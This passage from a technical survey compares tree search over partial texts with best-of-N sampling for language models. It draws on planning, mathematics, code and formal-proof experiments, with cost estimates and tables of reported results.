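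Albinhassan and colleagues argue that a search without validity rules has to drop unlikely tokens and may lose the solution with them. This could explain why unguided search did worse than sampling with the 70B model. But they don't report how many tokens the unguided search kept at each node, and didn't test whether a correct plan was still in the tree when the search failed.

The grammar-only results suggest that pruning is not the whole explanation. The Blocksworld grammar uses few words, so a search can keep every token the grammar allows, as SEM-CTRL does, and every correct plan stays in the tree. If the grammar-only search worked this way, pruning can't explain why it solved two fewer problems than best-of-N with the 70B model.

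That search also failed differently from sampling. It returned a valid plan on 46 of the 50 problems, but only 31 of those plans reached the goal. The robot could carry out the other 15, but they left the blocks in the wrong place. Best-of-N returned a valid plan on 33 problems, and all 33 were correct.

One possible cause is that the tree search used greedy rollouts, while best-of-N sampled at a temperature of 1, which produces more varied plans. Random rollouts also did better at large budgets in the code search of Zhang and colleagues. Another possible cause is that the reward gives a higher score to plans that end nearer the goal. This could keep the search near a plan that almost works when the solution needs a different start.

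An experiment could separate these causes in three stages:

1. Use a planning program to list the correct plans for each problem, up to some length. Run the language model along each plan and record how it ranks every token the plan needs. This shows which problems still have a correct plan in the tree when the search keeps the top 3, 10 or 50 tokens.
2. Run the unguided search at each of these cut-offs and with the whole vocabulary, keeping the rollouts, the reward and the number of complete plans the same. If pruning is the cause, the extra failures should occur mainly on problems with no correct plan left in the tree, and they should disappear as the cut-off rises.
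3. Hold the cut-off fixed and replace the greedy rollouts with sampled ones. Best-of-N should use the same cut-off, so that neither method can reach tokens that the other can't.

The first stage needs no search at all and would already show how often pruning could be to blame.

### What the search costs

Albinhassan and colleagues compared SEM-CTRL, using the 70B model, with three reasoning models on the average number of tokens generated per problem. The three include DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from 2024.

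| Tasks | SEM-CTRL | o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | SEM-CTRL's checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 250 | 705 | 927 | 1,639 | 123 s |
| Puzzles | 123 | 1,191 | 3,017 | 3,185 | 16 s |
| Blocksworld | 589 | 1,545 | 2,346 | 2,458 | 36 s |

SEM-CTRL used 2.6 to 9.7 times fewer tokens than o4-mini, but token counts leave out the validity checks, which can take longer than generating the tokens. For example, if the 70B model generated 30 tokens per second, it would need about 20 seconds for the 589 tokens in Blocksworld, compared with 36 seconds for the checks.

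A comparison with best-of-N under the same check would be more useful for judging whether the tree search is worth the computation. Albinhassan and colleagues report the accuracy of best-of-N with the check, but not its token count or running time. Even if both methods used the same number of tokens, their waiting times could be very different, because best-of-N can draw its samples in parallel.

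### Fine-tuning makes the search shorter

A better prior should lead the search to a solution sooner. Albinhassan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 1B model on different shares of PlanBench's training data and running each version on the same 50 Blocksworld problems. The last column shows the average number of complete plans the search generated before it found a correct one.

| Training data used | Greedy decoding (% solved) | SEM-CTRL (% solved) | Plans written |
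|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76 | 71.1 |
| 5% | 12 | 58 | 53.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 76 | 46.0 |
| 20% | 16 | 90 | 30.0 |
| 50% | 16 | 88 | 17.4 |
| 100% | 14 | 88 | 13.2 |

Fine-tuning on all the data cut the search from 71 plans to 13 and raised accuracy by 12 points. The 70B model without fine-tuning needed 19 plans and solved 98 percent of the problems. Fine-tuning alone did little for greedy decoding, which never solved more than 16 percent. With the smallest amount of training data, SEM-CTRL solved nine fewer problems than it did without fine-tuning, and Albinhassan and colleagues don't explain why.

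The averages appear to leave out problems that the search never solved. With all the training data, six problems remained unsolved. If the search had written 200 plans for each, those six alone would have brought the average to 24. Running the search on every problem therefore takes more computation than the last column shows.

The experiment didn't include best-of-N with the fine-tuned model and the full check. If a correct plan turns up within about 13 attempts on most problems, independent sampling might find it almost as quickly as tree search.

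### Planning knowledge in the check and the reward

Blocksworld is easy for an ordinary program at this size. Five blocks can be stacked in 501 arrangements, and the hand holds a block in another 365 states, so a problem has at most 866 states. A program that tries every legal action and records the states it has visited will always find a solution. Valmeekam and colleagues report that Fast Downward, a standard planning program, solved all 600 problems, averaging 0.12 seconds each.

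SEM-CTRL uses some of this planning knowledge, because the distance estimate in its Blocksworld reward comes from another planning program, Pyperplan. Tree search uses the estimate to choose where to search next. Best-of-N gains nothing from it, because it can only use the estimate to choose among finished plans, and a correct plan already gets the top score. Some of the 20 points that tree search adds for the 1B model may therefore come from the estimate.

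Two further runs would help show where those points come from. One would replace the distance estimate with a reward of 1 for a correct plan and 0 otherwise. The other would keep the estimate but give every legal token the same prior, to show how much the language model contributes.

The full check may also get too much credit, because its rule about the word "end" tests part of what makes a plan correct. Under this check, a model can't write "end" after a failed plan and often has to keep moving blocks. This may account for some of best-of-N's jump from 6 to 56 percent with the 1B model. Running the check with "end" allowed anywhere would separate the effect of knowing the rules from that of knowing the goal.

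Albinhassan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Enforcing Context-Sensitive Control for LLMs*, tried to learn the rules automatically instead of writing them by hand. A language model wrote strings under a simple grammar at eleven temperatures, a program labelled each string as valid or invalid, and a logic-based learner searched for conditions that fit all the labels. On two string tasks, the learner recovered exactly the rules a person would have written, and the 1B model then produced only valid strings. However, someone still had to write the simple grammar and the labelling program, and the method has not been tested on planning.

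### Reasoning models without a checker

In the comparison with reasoning models, SEM-CTRL had the advantage of a validity check and many attempts scored by a perfect judge, while the reasoning models had neither. In Blocksworld, o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview failed on 63 problems between them, and about 58 of those failures were invalid plans. A checker could have caught these and triggered another attempt.

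Valmeekam and colleagues tried this with o1-preview on 110 harder Blocksworld problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps. On its own, the model solved about 24 percent. When a checker reported the errors in each failed plan and the model tried again, it solved 98 percent within seven rounds. The cost rose from $52 to $139.

The prompt also matters at this level of accuracy. In the SEM-CTRL experiments, o1-preview solved 94.5 percent of the 600 standard problems, significantly fewer than the 96.8 percent that SEM-CTRL solved. Valmeekam and colleagues used a different prompt, with no worked example and a looser output format, and o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the same problems.

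Later models can solve much larger problems without a checker. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports tests of models on 45 new Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of them without tools, and the best of three planning programs solved 29 within half an hour per problem. Albinhassan and colleagues did not test SEM-CTRL on problems of this size. With hundreds of blocks on the table, the check could allow hundreds of choices for a single action instead of at most 15, and the plans can exceed 1,000 steps.

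## When does tree search beat best-of-N sampling?

Tree search can save the most work on long problems where one wrong step ruins the answer. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right with probability 0.8. A complete attempt is right with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. Independent sampling needs about 87 attempts on average to produce one correct solution, or about 1,735 steps.

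Now suppose a program can check every step perfectly. It discards a wrong step immediately and the model generates another, so each step takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average. The whole solution takes 25 steps. The table gives the results for other cases.

| Steps in the solution | Chance that a step is right | Complete attempts needed | Steps written by independent sampling | Steps written with a perfect step checker |
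|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 15 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 165 | 22 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 87 | 1,735 | 25 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 7,523 | 301,000 | 50 |

The saving is very large on long, hard problems and small on short or easy ones. Real step checkers also make mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5 percent of good steps and the search never returns to them, the search keeps a given correct path of 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. These wrong rejections matter most when there is only one good way to continue. If the model can easily write another good step that the checker accepts, they raise the total only from 25 steps to about 26.

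Suppose the checker also accepts 20 percent of wrong steps. An accepted step is then right 95 percent of the time, so only 36 percent of finished solutions are correct, and a program without a reliable test of finished answers returns a wrong one almost two times in three. If the program has such a test, it can start again whenever a solution fails, and it needs about 70 steps in total, still far fewer than 1,735.

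### Going back after a misleading score

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this comparison. The goal is to sample only correct answers, keeping their relative probabilities under the model. If a program draws whole answers and discards the wrong ones, the number of answers it must draw grows with the largest factor by which this restriction raises any answer's probability, which is 1/0.0115, or 87, in the example. If the program filters one step at a time, the number of steps it must draw grows with the largest factor for a single step, here 1.25, multiplied by the number of steps in an answer. With a factor of 2 at each of 20 steps, filtering whole answers requires drawing about a million answers, while filtering each step requires drawing about 40 steps.

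To filter steps, the program needs the value of each prefix, which is its expected reward. It picks the next step with probability proportional to the model's probability for that step times the value of the resulting prefix. Exact values would produce the correct mix of answers, but a trained value network only approximates them, and small errors can build up over a long text.

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with strings of the letters a, b and c, where a string is correct if it contains no c. The model picks all three letters equally often, so the correct strings should contain about as many a's as b's. Suppose the value network overrates every prefix ending in the letter a by 10 percent. The program then picks the letter a 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. In a string of 10,000 letters, that gives about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, whereas chance alone usually moves the count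 by only about 50. The program still produces only correct strings, but in almost entirely the wrong proportions.

In another of their examples, the value estimates lag one step behind. The network gives the same score to a good next step and a bad one, so a program that only moves forward does no better than the unguided model. But the score does show whether the previous step was a mistake, so a program that can go back can undo it.

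Their method, VGB, wanders through the tree at random, moving both forward and back. At a prefix s, it chooses its next move according to these weights:

- going back one step: V(s)
- adding step a: P(a | s) · V(sa)

Here V is the estimated value and sa is the prefix after adding a. With exact values, the weights for adding a step sum to V(s), so half the moves go back. If the network gives a prefix a value of 0.6 but the prefixes that follow it average 0.2, the chance of going back rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent. The walk therefore visits an overrated prefix more often, but is also more likely to back out of it.

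If the estimates are wrong by at most a fixed factor and the score of a finished answer is exact, VGB provably comes as close as desired to the right mix. The number of moves it needs grows with the cube of the number of steps, and a small change reduces this to the square. Ignoring constant factors, the cube is 8,000 for 20 steps, which is more than the 1,735 steps that independent sampling needs in the example. For 40 steps, the cube is 64,000, while independent sampling needs 301,000 steps. Random backtracking therefore beats independent sampling only when answers are long or success is very rare.

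The guarantee is weaker if the estimates are accurate only on average. Typical correct answers still keep a reasonable probability, and best-of-N sampling can then choose among VGB's outputs. But the average error has to be small over prefixes of correct answers. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small average error over the model's ordinary output isn't enough for any efficient method. This is a problem for value networks, which usually learn from ordinary output.

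In the paper's experiments, VGB did well at completing strings of brackets with a small model trained for the task. With a similar number of calls to the model, no setting of two simpler block-by-block methods was both more accurate and more varied. The gains were slight in writing test cases for Python functions with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small 2024 model. About 37.4 percent of VGB's outputs were distinct, compared with 37.0 percent for step-by-step filtering. The benefits mostly came with extra computation.

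Like Monte Carlo tree search, VGB can abandon a prefix whose continuations turn out badly, although tree search can't do this once it has committed to the prefix. VGB keeps no visit counts or averages, so it is not a form of Monte Carlo tree search.

### A comparison on 23 sets of mathematics problems

Cinquin and colleagues ran one of the broadest direct comparisons of the two methods. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model trained for mathematics, with the process reward model made for it. The 23 problem sets range from school arithmetic to competition problems. Each action in the tree search was a paragraph of the solution. Best-of-8 sampling returned the answer whose last step scored highest.

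| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens generated (millions) | Searches that reached a finished answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7 | 82 | 98.2 |
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4 | 82 | 98.2 |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6 | 56 | 97.9 |
| Beam search | 71.9 | 210 | 96.5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 | 894 | 97.8 |
| Best-first search | 46.0 | 652 | 52.7 |

Monte Carlo tree search generated about eleven times as many tokens as best-of-8 and had a slightly lower average score. The difference was not statistically significant, and it came entirely from one problem set. On MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test with four options, tree search scored 31.7 percent, not far above guessing, while best-of-8 scored 74.0 percent. Without that set, tree search averaged 73.0 percent and best-of-8 averaged 72.6 percent. Across all 23 sets, tree search was ahead on ten, behind on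 eleven and level on two.

The two methods seem to have been about equally accurate, but tree search used far more computation. Tree search's largest leads included ten percentage points on each of the two AIME competitions, which is only three more problems out of 30 each time.

Best-first search kept moving between unfinished solutions and completed an answer only about half the time. Taking the best of several candidates at each step was much more accurate, but raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 didn't help, even though it more than tripled the number of tokens.

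Cinquin and colleagues also tried to find the highest-scoring next step more efficiently. Their program stops sampling when the expected improvement in the best score falls below a set threshold. Suppose the best candidate so far scores 0.7, and the next is equally likely to score 0.5 or 0.9. Another sample would improve the best score by 0.1 on average, so the program stops if the threshold is higher than 0.1. Two versions of this rule found higher-scoring steps but didn't produce more correct answers. They reached 70.5 and 71.4 percent, both significantly below best-of-8.

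The eight independent samples included a correct answer 79.8 percent of the time, so a perfect judge choosing among them would have added seven percentage points without generating any more text.

### Why the step scores gave poor guidance

Cinquin and colleagues measured the correlation between the reward model's score for each step and whether the final answer was correct. It was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They suggest that the reward model did not learn during training which steps deserve credit for a good result.

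Some of this decline is unavoidable, because a solution that starts correctly can still go wrong later. If a solution has 20 steps, each right with probability 0.98, even a perfect step checker's verdicts would correlate with the final result at only 0.67 ten steps before the end, compared with 1 at the last step. Also, only longer solutions have a step that far from the end, and they may come from harder problems. The drop from 0.5 to 0.37 therefore doesn't prove that the model judges early steps especially badly. The low correlation at the end is clearer evidence of a problem, since by then the scorer can read the whole solution.

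Even if early scores are unavoidably weak, they can mislead a search that relies on them at every step. The scorer was also less reliable on unfamiliar problems. The correlation was higher on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied its training problems, than on the other sets.

This explanation fits best-first search and the methods that pick the best next step, but it doesn't fully fit Monte Carlo tree search. In this experiment, Monte Carlo tree search completed every new prefix with a rollout and used only the scores of finished answers. This avoided the unreliable early scores, which may be why it did relatively well, but it had to spend compute on all the rollouts. It also relied on the same imperfect scores of finished answers as best-of-8.

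### Problem difficulty and scorer accuracy in 2024

Two 2024 studies had already found that the value of search depends on the problem and the scorer. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model from 2023, on 500 MATH problems. A process reward model scored the solution steps, and each method could generate the equivalent of up to 256 answers.

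With small budgets, beam search was clearly better than best-of-N. With large budgets, it often did worse. They then sorted the problems into five levels according to how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts:

- On the two easiest levels, larger budgets made beam search less accurate, while best-of-N showed no such decline.
- On the next two levels, beam search was consistently better.
- On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

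On easy problems, most samples are already right, so the search can improve little, and it has more chances to find an answer that the scorer overrates. Some of the search's solutions ended in repeated, empty steps, and others had only one or two steps. On harder problems, independent samples are rarely correct, so even imperfect guidance can help.

Their third method, lookahead search, writes up to k more steps greedily before scoring a candidate. They count it as using k + 1 times as much computation as beam search, so with k = 3, a budget of 64 answers allows only 16 beams. It generally did worst at the same budget. Snell and colleagues consider it representative of Monte Carlo tree search with a trained scorer, but it has no visit counts and can't return to a branch it has dropped. The result is therefore better evidence against lookahead that uses this much computation than against Monte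 Carlo tree search as a whole.

Choosing the search method and settings according to a problem's difficulty nearly beat best-of-N with a quarter of the computation (16 answers instead of 64). This comparison excludes the 2,048 samples per problem used to estimate difficulty. A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), found that the best method also depends heavily on the language model and the process reward model.

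In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) asked how accurate a scorer has to be for tree search to be useful. They had CodeLlama 13B, a 2023 model, write database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. To simulate scorers of different quality, they randomly replaced the true score s with 1 − s. They compared best-of-N sampling with a tree search that completed an answer from each new step and passed the maximum score back up the tree.

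When the simulated scorer was right at most 80 percent of the time, tree search was the worst method. When the scorer was right 90 percent of the time, tree search's accuracy rose sharply and it began to overtake the other methods. A search that keeps the maximum score is sensitive to scoring errors because it scores so many programs. If the scorer is 80 percent accurate, a completely wrong program has a 20 percent chance of a top score, so the chance that at least one of ten such programs gets a top score is 89 percent. With a 90 percent accurate scorer, that chance is still 65 percent.

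Tree search did not beat best-of-N even with a real scorer that was 90 percent accurate. Given the results of running each query, GPT-3.5 picked the correct query from a pair 90 percent of the time on the Spider problem set. With this scorer, tree search solved 66.0 percent of the problems and best-of-N solved 67.0 percent. With a fine-tuned scorer, tree search solved 67.5 percent and best-of-N solved 70.3 percent. Only best-of-N solved 28 of the Spider problems in this comparison. Tree search failed on 17 of them because the scorer ranked a wrong program above a correct one, and on the other 11 because the search stopped before finding a correct program.

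Even with a perfect scorer, tree search beat best-of-N by a statistically significant margin on only one of the three problem sets, Spider, where accuracy rose from 71.0 to 76.2 percent. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. On the Bird set of database questions, with CodeLlama 13B as the scorer, it took 296 seconds per problem, while best-of-N took 17. The 90 percent threshold is therefore specific to this search and these tasks, and another design could need a better scorer or work with a worse one.

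### Programs with tests

Tests give code a more reliable reward than most trained scorers can. *Seed-CTS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a token-level search much like the one in the earlier code experiments, with the five most probable tokens at each node, random rollouts and averaged rewards. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. The table compares the search with the coverage of independent samples on competition problems from LiveCodeBench. Both used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model.

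| Problems | Programs per problem, tree search | Solved by tree search (%) | Independent samples | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 10 | 64.8 | 10 | 57.5 |
| Medium | 47 | 74.3 | 50 | 65.7 |
| Medium | 80 | 77.0 | 100 | 68.3 |
| Hard | 29 | 17.9 | 50 | 17.4 |
| Hard | 68 | 21.2 | 100 | 19.7 |
| Hard | 242 | 30.5 | – | – |

On the 245 medium problems, tree search led sampling by seven to nine points without generating more programs. On the 151 hard problems, its lead was small: it solved about 32 (21.2 percent) to sampling's 30 (19.7 percent), though with a third fewer programs. The paper's main result of 30.5 percent took 242 programs per problem. If sampling's coverage kept rising by 2.3 points with each doubling, as it did between 50 and 100 samples, it would reach about 23 percent at 242 samples.

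The averages for tree search suggest that it stopped once a program passed. If independent sampling did the same, the coverage figures imply that it would write about 37 programs per medium problem, instead of 100, to reach 68.3 percent. Tree search would still be ahead, because it reached 72.0 percent with 24 programs.

It's less clear which tests guided the search. The text mentions public tests, but the reward formula appears to include the private ones too. If the search used only public tests, the comparison favours sampling, because coverage assumes that someone always picks out a correct sample when there is one. If it also used the private tests, both sets of figures assume perfect selection, but the search had detailed feedback that a programmer facing a new problem wouldn't have.

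Wang and colleagues also checked whether the search finds better beginnings or just makes more attempts. They added the best path from each tree to the prompt and sampled new programs. With Qwen2.5 14B, this raised the success rate of a single attempt on the hard problems by about 25 percent relative to the original prompt. Part of that gain is expected because, for a solved problem, the best path is the beginning of a program already known to work.

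*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares Monte Carlo tree search with majority voting, using the same computation per problem for both. The comparison uses newer models, Qwen3 from 2025, and each model also scored its own steps. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | AIME, majority vote | AIME, tree search | LiveCodeBench, majority vote | LiveCodeBench, tree search |
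|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 28.3 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.3 | 38.3 | 26.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 46.7 | 43.3 | 29.4 | 34.0 |

Tree search beat majority voting on code with all three models, by 2.8 to 4.6 points. In mathematics, the two methods were about equal, differing by only one or two of the 60 problems. But majority voting, unlike best-of-N, doesn't use the scorer. It also suits short numerical answers better than programs, which can be written differently and still do the same thing. Best-of-N with the same scorer might have closed some of the gap on code. Xu and colleagues' own method, which combines parts of different attempts, had the highest accuracy on code, solving 37.1 percent of the problems with the 14B model.

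### Making the comparison fair

Many papers compare tree search with a single greedy answer, which doesn't show whether the tree was necessary. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that searches in mathematics and programming often gain 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding. Best-of-N sampling also beats greedy decoding, so the useful comparison is between tree search and best-of-N with the same scorer, prompt and limits on which tokens the model can use. Both methods also have to be judged by the same measure, either coverage or the success rate after selection.

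The budget should include scoring as well as writing. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the cost of generation, scoring, checking and elapsed time separately. They approximate the total computation as

C ≈ 2 · P_model · T_model + 2 · P_scorer · T_scorer + C_check

P is the number of parameters in each network, T is the number of tokens it processes, and C_check is the computation needed to run tests or other checks. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model writes a solution of 20 steps with 50 tokens each, and a scorer of the same size judges it after every step. If the scorer rereads the whole prefix each time, it processes 10,500 tokens, so scoring takes more than ten times as much computation as writing. If it stores its earlier calculations, it processes only 1,000 tokens, and scoring takes as much computation as writing. Best-of-N sampling avoids the repeated rereading because it scores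 each answer once.

Tree search can produce the same number of answers with fewer tokens because it generates each shared prefix only once. If four answers of 1,000 tokens share their first 500, the model generates 2,500 tokens instead of 4,000. Comparing the two methods by the number of finished answers ignores this reduction, and can also ignore the tokens in partial answers that the search abandons. Counting every generated token once avoids both errors.

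The comparison also depends on how each method's settings are chosen. For each budget, *SETS* (2025) plots the highest accuracy a method reaches with any of the settings tried within that budget. This prevents a badly tuned baseline from making a new method look good. But tree search usually has more settings to try than best-of-N, so it has more chances of a lucky result. Tuning on one set of problems and testing on another removes that advantage.

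Best-of-N sampling can be much faster than tree search even when both generate the same number of tokens. Suppose a graphics processor can generate 16 texts at once, each at 50 tokens per second. Sixteen independent answers of 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds. A tree search that generates the same 16,000 tokens one branch at a time takes 320 seconds, because each simulation needs the result of the previous one. Running four simulations at once cuts this to 80 seconds, but those four then start without one another's results.

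Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, measured a similar effect for long single answers. With the 2025 model s1.1-32B on MATH-500, making one answer longer used fewer tokens than voting among several parallel answers, but voting could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. A comparison should therefore report both tokens and seconds. A user waiting for an answer cares most about seconds, but an operator serving many users at once may care more about total computation, since other requests can keep the processor busy.

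### Conditions that favour each method

The success rate of a single sample limits how much computation any search can save. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, independent sampling needs 1/p attempts on average, provided a reliable test can recognize success. Even a perfect search has to write one complete answer, so it can reduce the amount of text by a factor of at most 1/p. If p is 0.2, that factor is five, and a method that spends ten times as much computation per answer will use more computation than independent sampling. If p is 0.001, the factor is 1,000, which leaves room for a large saving.

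Tree search is therefore most likely to beat best-of-N sampling when correct answers are rare, solutions are long and a reliable signal can distinguish good beginnings from bad ones. That signal can come from tests that give partial credit or from an accurate value network. An exact validity check also helps, as it did in the SEM-CTRL experiments. A scorer trained well on a narrow task can be enough, as Ugadiarov and colleagues' value network was in the Game of 24.

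Best-of-N sampling is the better choice when the model often succeeds without search, when answers are short, or when the scorer can judge finished answers but not partial ones. It also suits systems that need a quick response and can run many samples in parallel. When the samples often contain a correct answer that the scorer fails to pick, as in the mathematics experiments of Cinquin and colleagues, improving the scorer is likely to help more than using tree search.

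If a system can reliably test finished answers, it can draw a few independent samples first and search only if they all fail. Suppose the samples solve 80 percent of the problems and a search takes eleven times as much computation as the samples. The combined method then uses, on average, 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3.2 times as much computation as sampling alone, compared with eleven times for searching on every problem.

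## Does search over partial texts still help models trained to reason?

Most of the models in the experiments above write a solution straight through, so a tree search gives them a way to go back that they otherwise lack. Since September 2024, AI companies have released reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, trying an approach, checking the result and starting again if something is wrong. A tree search around such a model may repeat work that the model already does in its chain of thought.

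### Trying and checking within one answer

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model of that name. In reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the model wrote a group of answers to each question, and each answer received a reward r, mainly for a correct result. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

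A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct one's normalized score is about 1.7 and the others' are about −0.6. Guo and colleagues report that checking and backtracking both emerged during training, although the reward did not cover either.

Self-correction can make a single attempt far more reliable. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, each step is right with probability 0.8 and a complete attempt succeeds 1.2 percent of the time. If the model notices and repairs 95 percent of its wrong steps, each step ends up right with probability 0.99, and the solution succeeds 82 percent of the time. The model writes about 24 steps per attempt, roughly as many as a search with a perfect step checker. An outer search could therefore reduce the amount of text by a factor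 of at most 1.2, compared with 87 without self-correction.

On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.8 percent and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. It used fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, which doesn't do this kind of thinking, solved 24.7 percent with an average of 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, although the 16 answers together used more tokens than one DeepSeek-R1 answer.

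Rollouts also take more tokens when chains are long. If a search runs four rollouts from the middle of an 8,800-token chain, scoring that node takes 17,600 tokens. Scoring 50 such nodes takes as many tokens as generating 100 independent full-length answers.

Repeated attempts still help, because a model sometimes gets stuck in a wrong line of reasoning and a fresh sample can avoid it. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent with one answer and 86.7 percent with majority voting. For 90.0 percent of the problems, at least one of 64 samples was correct. Voting therefore solved about 26 problems, and picking a correct sample whenever one existed would have solved only one more. Harder tasks left more room for improvement. DeepSeek-R1 solved 34.4 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench.

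### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek tried tree search early in the development of DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, so that the search could explore a solution in parts. The search, guided by a value network, found answers to a set of training questions. They then trained the language model and the value network on those answers, and repeated the process. AlphaZero had improved at Go and chess in much the same way.

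Guo and colleagues had two problems when they scaled up the method. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so they limited how far the search could expand each node. This could trap the model in a local optimum, a solution that looks better than its neighbours but is worse than others elsewhere in the tree. They also found it hard to train a value network accurate enough to keep improving the model. The value network guided every step of the search, so its mistakes directly affected the text.

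Self-correction may make that training even harder. In the 20-step example, a solution ends up correct 83 percent of the time if its first step is right and 78 percent of the time if it is wrong, because the model usually repairs the mistake. The two prefixes are so close in value that it would take more than 700 rollouts from each to make the difference twice its standard error. A process reward model could mark the wrong step more clearly, but a search that dropped every prefix containing a wrong step would discard many solutions that the language model would have fixed.

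Guo and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the attempt, so it is hard to tell how far it fell short or whether a looser limit would have helped. They say that the failure doesn't rule out tree search for building reasoning models, and that tree search can improve answers at inference when a trained value network is available. They had difficulty using search to improve the model itself over repeated rounds.

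### Tree search during training

In their survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues distinguish two uses of a reward. Reinforcement learning uses it to change the model permanently, while search uses it only to guide the answer to one problem. Search during training combines the two uses, and the trained model can then answer without a tree search.

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers often stalls because the model no longer explores enough. *DeepSearch* (2025) addresses this by adding tree search to the training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 62.95 percent on mathematical benchmarks, the best result for its size at the time, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. The model was about 450 times smaller than DeepSeek-R1, so the result doesn't show that the method would have worked at DeepSeek's scale. The benefit also isn't guaranteed, since Feng and colleagues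 found that answers from tree search were barely better training data than answers from ordinary sampling.

### Formal proof

Tree search during training has worked on a large scale in formal mathematics, where a proof checker gives an exact reward. AlphaProof, developed by Hubert and colleagues, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each action is a tactic, a short command that transforms the goals still to be proved. Lean rejects tactics that don't work and shows the new goals after those that do.

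One tactic can split a goal into several subgoals that all need a proof. In the search tree, one successful branch is therefore enough at an ordinary node, but every branch has to succeed at a split. Each tactic has a reward of −1, which favours short proofs. The value of a split is that of its hardest subgoal, so if two subgoals need three and eight more tactics, the value is −8 instead of −11. This encourages the program to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

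AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and suggests tactics and predicts the value. It trained on about 80 million formal problems, which another model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. The main training took about 80,000 days of processor time on Google's TPU chips. It also reduced the amount of search needed. The final network proved about 30 percent of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions proved fewer even with far more search.

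AlphaProof also proved more problems when it used more computation on each one. In test-time reinforcement learning, it generates variants of a hard problem and trains on them before trying the original again. The table shows the percentage of problems proved on MiniF2F, which contains school competition problems, and PutnamBench, which contains problems from a university competition.

| Method and average TPU time per problem | MiniF2F | Past IMO problems | PutnamBench |
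|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, 2 minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Tree search, 12 hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| With test-time training, 50 days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| With test-time training, 500 days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Increasing the search time from two minutes to 12 hours multiplied it by 360, so each doubling added about 1.2 points on the IMO problems and 1.4 on PutnamBench. From 12 hours to 500 days, training on variants added about 1.5 and 1.7 points per doubling, slightly more than search had, but search alone might also have kept improving at those budgets.

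Two other provers from 2025, Kimina-Prover Preview and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, write explanations and formal proofs together instead of searching through single tactics. They proved 1.6 and 5.3 percent of the PutnamBench problems, far below AlphaProof's result with two minutes of search. The gap was smaller on MiniF2F, where they proved 80.7 and 88.9 percent and AlphaProof proved 96.3 percent, although AlphaProof used a corrected version of the problems.

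These comparisons can't show how much of AlphaProof's lead came from tree search, because the systems also differ in their training. HyperTree Proof Search, an older prover that also uses tree search, proved 41.0 percent of MiniF2F, less than half of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's share. AlphaProof's network also proposes tactics from the current goals without a long chain of thought. AlphaProof's success is therefore strong evidence for tree search with an exact checker, but not for adding tree search to a model that already reasons at length.

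### From tokens to whole answers and programs

Many recent systems avoid the huge tree of tokens by making each branch larger.

| Unit of search | What a new branch does | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Adds one token to a prefix | A rollout or a value network |
| Reasoning step | Adds a sentence or paragraph | A rollout or a trained scorer |
| Whole answer | Writes a new answer or revises one | A test of the answer |
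| Agent program | Changes the program that runs the model | Results on a set of tasks |

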